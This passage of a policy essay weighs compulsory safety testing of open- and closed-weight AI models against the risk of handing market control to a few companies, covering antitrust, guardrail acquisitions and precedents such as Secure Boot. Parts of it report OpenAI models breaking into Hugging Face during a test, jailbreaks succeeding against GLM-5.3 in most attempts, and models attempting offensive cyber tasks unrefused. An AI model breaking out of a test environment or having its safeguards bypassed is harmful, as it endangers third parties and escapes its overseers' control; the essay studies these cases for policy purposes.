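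### The case for open weights

The reports of a possible ban had also prompted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and organised by Microsoft. Willison counted 235 companies among its signatories by early August. The first 25 included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

Its argument about competition is that if many organisations can build on a capable model, they don't have to pay frontier prices for every task, and no supplier can lock them in. This is largely right, and Amodei agreed with much of it. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or stops selling to hospitals. An open model therefore gives users a replacement, which makes it harder for any closed provider to become a chokepoint.

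The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and a single breach or outage affects everyone who depends on them. This is a strong reason not to require everyone to use closed models, but a weaker reason not to require testing, since a model that passes a test can still be open. The signatories do not discuss pre-release testing directly, but they oppose "premature restrictions on open models" and want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". A government that waits for demonstrated harm will act too late if the model is open and the harm is large.

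The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. The refusal at Hugging Face supports their case, but Project Glasswing weakens it, because it gave defenders a powerful closed model before attackers had anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the project's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which runs the project, but even a much lower number would show that defenders can benefit from a model the public cannot download. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation were launch partners in Glasswing, and all three signed the open letter. A small company that has just suffered a break-in is much less likely to be included in such a project.

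The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer those risks almost entirely with examples from computer security, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Their letter does not discuss biology, the subject on which Amodei disagreed most sharply. He worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population takes years even if all goes well. He presented this as a worry to test, not as an established fact. If he is right, attackers would have an advantage in biology even if defenders had the same model.

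Commercial interests partly explain which companies signed and which didn't, as Axios notes. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run. But OpenAI signed even though it also sells mostly closed models.

### Do compulsory checks push people elsewhere?

The usual objection to compulsion is that criminals will ignore the check and that honest people who dislike it will move to less supervised systems, which would leave everyone less safe than before.

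The first claim is correct about checks on users but mostly wrong about checks on developers. A criminal can delete a filter from a private copy of a model but lacks the computing power to train a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. If both countries required tests before release, the rules would cover about 90% of that computing power. Developers at this scale are few and easy to find, and most would obey a law that threatened their business.

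A rule that applied only in the United States would be much weaker. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general capability. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and came out four weeks after Kimi's weights. If an American test had kept Ergo off the market, the public could still have downloaded a Chinese model that scored higher. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

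Gomes develops the second claim most fully. If governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries that cannot train their own models to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to shift to suppliers outside Western regulation. The authorities would then see less of what people do with AI than before the restriction.

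The evidence is less direct than the argument:

- **Chip smuggling.** The US Department of Justice broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some buyers evade a restriction. It doesn't show what share of buyers do, and smugglers' customers may get fewer chips at higher prices than they would have in an open market.
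- **Banned tools at work.** In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These were employers' bans, not laws. "Suspected" covers a lot, and there is no figure for how many employees stopped using the tools.
- **The number of open models.** Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. They multiplied while almost nobody restricted them, so the number says little about what a restriction would do.

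Safety checks plausibly lead some users to switch to models without them, but none of this evidence measures how many. The Hugging Face incident is closer to what Gomes describes, because a legitimate user made that switch, but it is a single incident.

Gomes expects a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, to keep a larger share of activity where someone can audit it. Gomes also favours controls in chips over restrictions on models. A pre-release test that most models pass is different from the blanket restriction Gomes criticises. The displacement argument counts mainly against tests that are slow or expensive, or that block many harmless models.

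### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed estimate for computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

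AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, from some that a technically minded beginner could manage to others that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February. The second put models in simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as a closed model from the previous November. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. The networks also have no active defenders, so success in them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

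The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, tested the same model independently. Its cyber result, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), matches AISI's result on short tasks. Other researchers have used broader measures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of general capability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report on a computer-security version in *The Epoch Brief*. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

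| Who measured it | Capability | Date of estimate | How far the best open-weight model trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models* | General | May 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI | General | Average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General and cyber | July 2026 | About 6 months in general, about 4 on cyber |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
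| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Developers can train a model towards the questions in public tests, so the shortest estimates may slightly understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. All the estimates also measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available, and its developer may have had it for some time before that.

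On 8 December, AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held". In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi, whose weights became public in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model finished the hardest network. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos, while anyone can download Kimi. AISI estimated that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

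A compulsory check that covers only closed models delays misuse, probably by four to seven months in computer security. The delay is useful if defenders work quickly, as the Glasswing members did when they searched for flaws. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, which can take hospitals and small businesses a long time.

Such a check could even shorten the time defenders have before open models catch up. Suppose open models match a closed model five months after its release. If a compulsory test delays the closed model by a month and open developers face no test, defenders have four months instead of five, unless they can use the closed model during the test. The loss might be smaller because some open developers train on the outputs of closed models and would also have to wait.

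A check required only for closed models would also raise the cost of models that are already more expensive. A full run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Price already gives some users a reason to leave closed models, and such a law would add another. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem because it covers both open and closed models.

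### Can developers build in safeguards that last?

A compulsory test would threaten open weights much less if developers could make an open model that was safe even when hostile people had it. The best results so far come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to undo the effect of the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after their original training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search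 tool.

Filtering also requires developers to recognise dangerous text among billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that tolerates some mistakes in recognising it. The method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of parameters, which developers then delete. After biology was removed this way from a small model trained on Wikipedia, the model needed seven times as many retraining steps to recover the subject as one treated with a standard method for making models forget. In July 2026, Amodei called newer work by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" promising, but gave no results.

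These experiments used models far smaller than leading open ones such as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters. A larger model may be better at working out what its developers left out. The method also suits virology better than hacking. A developer can remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but hacking depends on ordinary programming skill, which is much of what customers pay for.

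Tests of leading open models in 2026 found much weaker protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so independent results carry more weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of an earlier Kimi model did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

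### Which risks justify compulsion?

The case is strongest for biological weapons that could start a pandemic. The victims would be strangers, possibly millions of them, and a head start of a few months would not be enough to protect them. Developers can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of an open model, which may let it pass a test. Compulsory testing would at least produce good evidence on how close open models are to giving this kind of help. That evidence is missing now, because the estimates of the gap cover general ability and computer security, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

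Computer security risks justify less restriction. The danger to third parties is real, and a test before release can warn defenders about the abilities attackers may soon have. Blocking a model permanently is harder to justify, because honest security staff need the same abilities and an equally capable open model is likely to appear within months. A compulsory test with early access for defenders, including small ones, fits the evidence better than a lasting restriction.

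An AI system can escape its developers' control before it is released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a check on public release would have come too late. This risk supports compulsory checks inside companies before they give a new model the tools and freedom to act, whether or not they later publish its weights.

The case for compulsory safety checks is weakest where the main person at risk is the user, who can choose a spending limit or a content filter and later remove it. Compulsory checks are also hard to justify for models well below the frontier, since people already have copies of equally capable ones. A rule that everyone must run a safety layer on a downloaded model is hard to justify too, because an attacker would switch the layer off and only honest users would have to put up with its mistakes.

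## How can a safety requirement hand control to one company?

A compulsory safety check can put one company in control, even though the law rarely names a supplier, because it changes what it costs to compete and whom customers feel safe buying from. The company may gain control over rivals that can't afford to comply or can't get approval, or over users who can reach a capability only through its check. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, which helps rivals but does little for users.

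### Compliance costs

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, and the staff, computing time and paperwork cost $3 million a year whatever the developer's size. Suppose also that a shared, open test suite would cut the bill to $60,000. These invented figures give the following shares of revenue:

| Developer's annual revenue | Own tests, $3 million | Shared tests, $60,000 |
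|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 50% | 1% |
| $500 million | 0.6% | 0.012% |
| $3 billion | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The smallest developer can't spend half its revenue on tests, so it will close, sell itself to a larger company, or give up its own model and build on one that a larger company has already tested. Its customers then move to the remaining developers, whose testing cost per customer falls, and all of this can happen without anyone planning it.

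With the shared suite, the smallest developer still pays 500 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest, but that share is only 1%, and few businesses close over a cost that size. Part of such a suite already exists in Inspect, the testing software that the UK AI Security Institute released as open source in 2024. Anyone can run it, but developers still need experts, such as virologists, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon.

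*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) compares AI rules to food safety rules, which big restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works for rules that are cheap to follow, but certifying frontier models may be expensive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

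### Detection data and secret rules

A company that sees more traffic also sees more attacks. Suppose a new way of tricking a model appears once in every 10 million requests. A provider that handles a billion requests a day sees it 100 times a day, while a rival with 10 million requests a day needs more than three months to collect as many examples. The larger provider can train a better classifier sooner, which attracts more customers and their traffic.

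Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe a similar loop for AI models in general, in which users supply data that improves the model and attracts more users. They argue that this loop does not make AI a natural monopoly. The loop may be weaker still for safety classifiers, because companies can get examples of attacks without watching customers. In 2025, Anthropic trained classifiers mainly on examples that AI models had written from a list of rules. Lakera, a Swiss startup, released a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and collected tens of millions of attempts.

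Secret rules are harder for a rival to get around. A company has a good reason not to publish how its classifier works, since attackers would use the information. But if regulators or large customers begin to treat that classifier's results as the definition of "safe", a rival can't show that its own product gives the same results without seeing the rules or testing the classifier on a large scale. The company can forbid such testing. Even a more accurate product may look worse, because every difference from the company's classifier counts as a mistake.

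Secret government criteria can have a similar effect. A company that has been through several of the National Security Agency's classified reviews will have a better idea of what passes than a newcomer will.

### Too few evaluators

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their tests and risk reports. Few organisations can do this work, because it requires secure facilities, access to unreleased models, and experts on weapons and hacking. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of a group that promotes licensed evaluators, mentions only "a few independent labs". Licence conditions strict enough to exclude incompetent evaluators will probably also exclude most new ones.

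If three evaluators can each review four models a year and fifteen models need approval, three must wait until the next year. An evaluator will make room for a large developer that hires it every year before a startup that may never return. Kahn reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, predicted "long queues" if a government agency did the testing. A shortage of private evaluators would produce the same queues, except that the evaluators could charge developers for earlier places.

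Credit ratings are a warning about official recognition. US regulators began officially recognizing particular rating agencies in 1975, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for about 95% of outstanding ratings. The three were already large in 1975, so recognition probably protected their position more than it created it. Anthropic proposes that governments and industry fund evaluators and set standards for them, to avoid a shortage of evaluators.

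### Bundling and blame

Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines how companies that dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems could extend their power into AI services by denying rivals something they need or cutting them off from customers. A safety requirement would give such companies another product to bundle. As of 2025, for example, Microsoft's Azure cloud applied a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosted, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off completely.

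If a law required every business to have a filter, Azure's customers would already have Microsoft's. An independent company with a better filter would have to persuade them to pay for a second. If too few did, the company would close, and Microsoft could then raise its price or tighten its filter with less fear of losing customers. An operating system's owner could do the same with a check built into every device. The histories of Secure Boot on PCs and Android show how such checks work in practice.

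Buyers may also prefer the market leader because choosing it protects them from blame. If a dangerous answer gets through, a hospital manager who picked the leader's classifier can point out that most other hospitals use it, while one who picked an obscure classifier will have to explain that choice. The leader therefore gains sales even if its classifier is no more accurate.

Replacing approval rules with lawsuits would not remove this advantage. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, and that the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December. Under strict liability, a careful choice of supplier is no defence, so a business will want a supplier rich enough to cover its losses, which also favours large companies. The state laws that protect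 organisations whose security programmes match a recognised standard are a better model, because a business can then use any supplier that meets the standard.

### Who is buying the guardrail companies?

Guardrail companies sell products that screen what goes into and comes out of AI models. Large security and networking companies have bought many of the independent ones since 2024:

| Buyer | Guardrail company | Announced |
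|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 |

Six different buyers acquired the six companies, so these deals are better evidence of bundling than of monopoly. A customer that already pays CrowdStrike to protect its laptops can now get AI guardrails from the same supplier. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also got early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The deals don't show anyone's market share, which is hard to measure when cloud companies include a filter in the price of a model.

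Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities. In August 2026 he said that competition between AI model developers looked healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). For now, he was more concerned about monopolies in chips, energy and construction, and about companies that might buy control of a chokepoint.

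Free classifiers limit what any guardrail company can charge. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, Google and IBM followed with their own in 2024, and OpenAI released one in 2025 that applies any written policy a developer gives it. A small company can download any of these and pay only for computing power. That advantage would largely disappear if a law accepted only certified products and nobody paid to certify the free ones.

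### Do the labs want rules that protect them?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each firm and costs each member of the public only a little, so the firms have much more reason to lobby. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. As one example, he showed that in the early 1930s states tended to set tighter limits on truck weights where railways had more business to lose.

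Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the FTC, added in 1983 that such rules often need a second group of supporters with a public-spirited reason. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on religious grounds, which politicians could quote, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops closed for the day.

In summer 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published proposals for regulating frontier AI. As Axios describes them, Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a model. Demis Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and Sam Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Campaign groups that want compulsory audits fit the role of the Baptists, who support a rule on principle. The labs could be both Baptists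 and bootleggers, since they may believe in the danger and also profit from the rule.

Provos (2026) argues in detail in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that Anthropic would profit from a safety requirement. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, and a law could make such spending a condition of entering the market. Cheap open models are the kind of substitute that Stigler had in mind. In July, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. A rule that delayed or excluded such models would help Anthropic keep its prices higher.

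Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in August. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that slowing the very best models would let challengers, including open-weight ones, catch up. He thought AI tended to concentrate power anyway because of the computing power it needs, and argued that fair institutions could spread power, just as courts protect people better than mobs do.

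Anthropic's framework covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a federal draft also used a revenue threshold of $500 million. These thresholds would normally exempt a ten-person startup, contrary to the warning in Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* that such a startup couldn't afford the rules. Amodei overstated one exemption when he said that California's SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold, because a smaller company that trains a large enough model must still report serious incidents.

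Provos objects that the spending test could catch a new lab before it has any revenue, and that Anthropic wants to replace the computing threshold with a test of capability as training gets cheaper. But $3 million of testing is only 0.3% of the budget of a lab that spends $1 billion a year. A few months' wait for approval could cost it much more. The exemptions free a ten-person company that builds on Claude from the testing law, but the company must still go through Anthropic's classifier.

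### What would show that a company is sincere?

Actions that hurt a company's business are better evidence than statements. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos from the public, although the decision also brought it publicity and grateful partners. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, as Kahn reports, but it was under heavy pressure to act. Neither case is conclusive. A company would be more convincing if it accepted a limit that hurt its business before an incident, while its rivals carried on.

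A company's response to proposed amendments is a clearer test of whether it wants safety or protection from competition. A company that wants safety should welcome changes that make compliance cheaper for its rivals without weakening the check, such as free public testing or open test suites. It should also accept an evaluator it didn't choose, and still support the same rule after falling behind the frontier.

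A company's claims about risk should also stay the same when they become inconvenient. Provos accuses Anthropic of inconsistency because it presented Mythos as a turning point for computer security, then played down a bypass of Fable's safeguards by pointing out that weaker models could reproduce the results. The two positions are compatible, because the bypass mostly turned up minor flaws that were already known, while the claims about Mythos concerned serious new ones. Describing the same capability differently in two disputes would be stronger evidence that Anthropic changes its claims to suit itself.

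Some executives may mainly want predictable rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Even a sincere company can write a rule that shuts out its rivals, so the effects of a proposal deserve more attention than the motives behind it.

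### The proposed antitrust exemption

AI companies could also create a compulsory check by agreement, without any new safety law. US antitrust law, which protects competition, makes this risky for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by their effects on competition, but condemn plain agreements to limit output regardless of the reasons for them. A joint pause in AI development looks much like such an agreement. Even if a court weighed the effects of a pause, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public.

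A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk. But Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. That inference is weak by itself, because a careful company would also ask about a waiver before doing something legal.

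A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing these risks was their "exclusive purpose". The Attorney General could ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

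Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped with the bill, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law prevents useful work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have discussed how to detect distillation, but antitrust concerns have kept them from discussing how to counter it. Official advice often takes months and doesn't stop private lawsuits. The article cites a 2015 law that gave companies similar protection for sharing information about cyberattacks. It also notes that no startup belongs to the Forum, whereas the bill would protect companies of any size.

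The part of the bill that covers information sharing seems fairly safe. The part that covers joint delays is much riskier for competition:

- Companies must notify the Justice Department but needn't wait for its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last.
- The notices stay secret, so a competitor that an agreement harms may never learn of it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) states that boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. In the bill itself, the clause that rules these out applies only to information sharing. For joint delays and limits, the main protection is the "exclusive purpose" test.

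Suppose the largest providers agreed to supply frontier models only to customers who ran a particular classifier. The bill covers agreements that limit the "use" of AI, so the providers could at least argue that it protected them. If a court accepted that argument, the classifier would become compulsory in practice for nearly everyone who needed a frontier model.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption and preferred guidance from the competition authorities. One cited "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more freedom to cooperate than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Sacks told the companies to stop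 asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The administration has taken a similar position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. The two requests can be consistent, because a company might want permission to coordinate until Congress acts. But Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Ferguson's suspicion would seem much more justified if Congress passed such a law and the companies still wanted the exemption.

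### Howard's warning, three years later

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was an early argument that safety rules concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a proposal to license frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so regulators would end up letting the public use only a restricted service. A few companies would keep the full model and use it to build better ones, while a licensing board decided who could compete with them. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

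His main prediction is untested in the United States because Congress has not passed a licensing law. The closest equivalent is the gap between insiders and outsiders that Project Glasswing and the export controls created, which supports part of his argument.

The general concentration Howard feared has not happened. International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* argues that the old technology giants have not come to dominate the market, and that OpenAI is the most visible consumer company while Anthropic appears to lead among businesses. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. This is only weak evidence against Howard, because he was predicting what would happen under licensing.

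He was too optimistic about newcomers. In 2023 he estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which any company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford. He also suggested that gamers could pool their graphics cards to train open models. Anthropic's framework now uses spending $1 billion a year on research as one criterion for a frontier developer, and the leading open models come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot AI.

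Howard also expected outsiders to obtain the full models by theft, bribery or blackmail. The Just Security article reports that a White House official has said Moonshot developed Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If that is right, Moonshot got much of what it needed to build an open model from a restricted service, without obtaining the full model, and the restriction protected Anthropic's position less than Howard would have expected.

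## What happened when other open systems gained compulsory safety checks?

Jeremy Howard's prediction about licensing can't be tested on AI yet, but several older open systems already have checks that nearly everyone goes through. Control of the check went to one company on PCs and Android phones. On the Ethereum blockchain, one company came close to controlling the check for a few months, and on the web, four browser makers share control. Email blocklists and social-media labelling services stayed optional, so they aren't covered here.

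| | Secure Boot on PCs | Android developer verification | Ethereum relays | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Malware that starts before the operating system | Fake apps from repeat fraudsters | Payments to and from sanctioned addresses | Eavesdropping and impersonated websites |
| Who wrote the rule | An industry group wrote the standard, and Microsoft required it on Windows PCs | Google | The US Treasury wrote the sanctions list, and each relay decided whether to apply it | Browser makers, partly through a forum they share with certificate authorities |
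| Who holds the keys or list | Microsoft and PC makers | Google | Each relay | Many certificate authorities, from lists that browser makers keep |
| Way round it | Add other keys or switch it off, on most PCs | Wait 24 hours, or install from a computer | Use another relay or none | Click through a warning |
| Measured safety gain | No figure for infections prevented | No figure for fraud prevented | Affected payments took longer but still went through | Encrypted page loads rose from under half to at least 95% |
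| Main complaint | Linux depends on a competitor's key | Developers need Google's permission even outside its store | A neutral network refused lawful users too | Browser makers can ruin a certificate authority |
| What changed | Microsoft replaced its keys late, in 2023–2026 | Google added exits and narrowed the first stage | Rival relays appeared, and the main sanctions ended | Certificates became free and publicly logged |

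### Secure Boot

The first program to run on a PC is the firmware, which the manufacturer stores on the motherboard. It starts a small program called a bootloader, which starts the operating system. Malware that replaces the bootloader runs before any antivirus program does. Secure Boot, a feature of the UEFI firmware standard, stops the firmware from running a bootloader that has no acceptable digital signature.

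On a Linux PC the check works as a chain:

1. The PC maker stores certificates in the firmware. Each contains a public key, with which the firmware can verify signatures made with the matching private key.
2. Microsoft uses its private key to sign a small first bootloader called the shim, and the firmware checks that signature.
3. The shim contains a certificate from the Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Debian or Fedora). It uses this to check the next bootloader and the core of the operating system.

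Microsoft therefore signs one small program for each distribution, which can then update everything else without asking.

Linux came to depend on Microsoft, a competitor, because PCs already contained Microsoft's certificates. PC makers had installed them after Microsoft made Secure Boot a condition of the Windows 8 logo in 2012. A Linux distribution could have asked every manufacturer to add another key, or told each new user to change the firmware settings, but getting a signature from Microsoft was much easier. According to the Debian wiki (2026), Microsoft is now "a gatekeeper for Linux" on most machines with Secure Boot, which is unpopular but a fact of life. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, says Microsoft signs a distribution's shim only after a public security review, so the process gets some outside scrutiny.

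The Windows 8 rules also required makers of Intel-type PCs to let owners install their own keys and switch Secure Boot off. The rules forbade an off switch on tablets with ARM processors, and owners could not install Linux on them. For Windows 10, Microsoft let manufacturers decide whether to include the off switch on PCs, and most still do. But judging by readers' comments on *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025), few Linux users install their own keys. One reader explained that the shim spares people from putting their machine into a special setup mode.

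The original certificates expired in 2026, the one behind the shim on 27 June and the one for Windows itself on 19 October. PCs kept working because, under the UEFI standard, firmware should ignore the dates and check only the signatures. But Microsoft can't sign anything new with the old key. The next time a distribution has to fix a security flaw in the shim, the new version will carry only a signature from Microsoft's 2023 key, and a PC without the 2023 certificate won't start it.

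Engineers usually start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which for a 15-year certificate from 2011 would have been around the end of 2018. According to the Debian wiki, Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but didn't start signing other organisations' software with the relevant one until October 2025. Debian and Red Hat responded with shims that carry both the old and new signatures, so they start on both old and new machines. Manufacturers were already shipping some new PCs with only the new certificates, and older Linux software would not start on them.

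Old PCs are the harder problem. They need one update that adds the new certificate and another that replaces the key authorising such changes. Richard Hughes, who maintains the main Linux service for firmware updates, puts the success rates at about 99% and 98%, according to Edge. If the failures are independent, about 3% of machines miss at least one update. According to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*, HP and Fujitsu block the certificate update on some machines until the owner has installed newer firmware, because PCs had failed to start after the update. At least one manufacturer has lost the private key it needs to authorise changes on its own PCs.

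Microsoft's delay made work for every Linux distribution at once, and none of them could have started the replacement earlier. The delay doesn't look like an attack on Linux, since Windows users needed the same updates.

The safety gain is plausible but hard to measure. The Debian wiki, which criticises the replacement, still advises users not to switch Secure Boot off because it blocks malware that would otherwise persist across restarts, but the wiki gives no figure for infections prevented. In 2023, researchers found malware called BlackLotus that got past the check on fully updated Windows 11 PCs by loading an old Microsoft bootloader that had a known flaw but a valid signature.

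### Android developer verification

Android has always allowed "sideloading", or installing apps from outside the phone's official store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it even for apps they distributed outside that store. The rule applies to certified devices, the phones and tablets that ship with Google's own apps and services.

*A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) argues that developer registration is needed because anonymity lets fraudsters release a new malicious app soon after Google takes one down. Frey compares registration to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening, because Google would confirm the developer's identity without reviewing the app. A Brazilian banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

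Google's main evidence is an internal analysis that found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reported over 90 times more. Neither announcement explains whether the ratio compares malicious apps, installations or infection rates, so it isn't clear whether the danger grew or Google changed how it counted. A high ratio is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't show how much malware registration would prevent, because a criminal may register with a stolen or borrowed identity.

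To register, developers pay a one-time fee of $25, verify their identity with a government-issued document and accept Google's terms. They also give Google each app's identifier and evidence that they hold its signing key. A system service on the phone then checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer.

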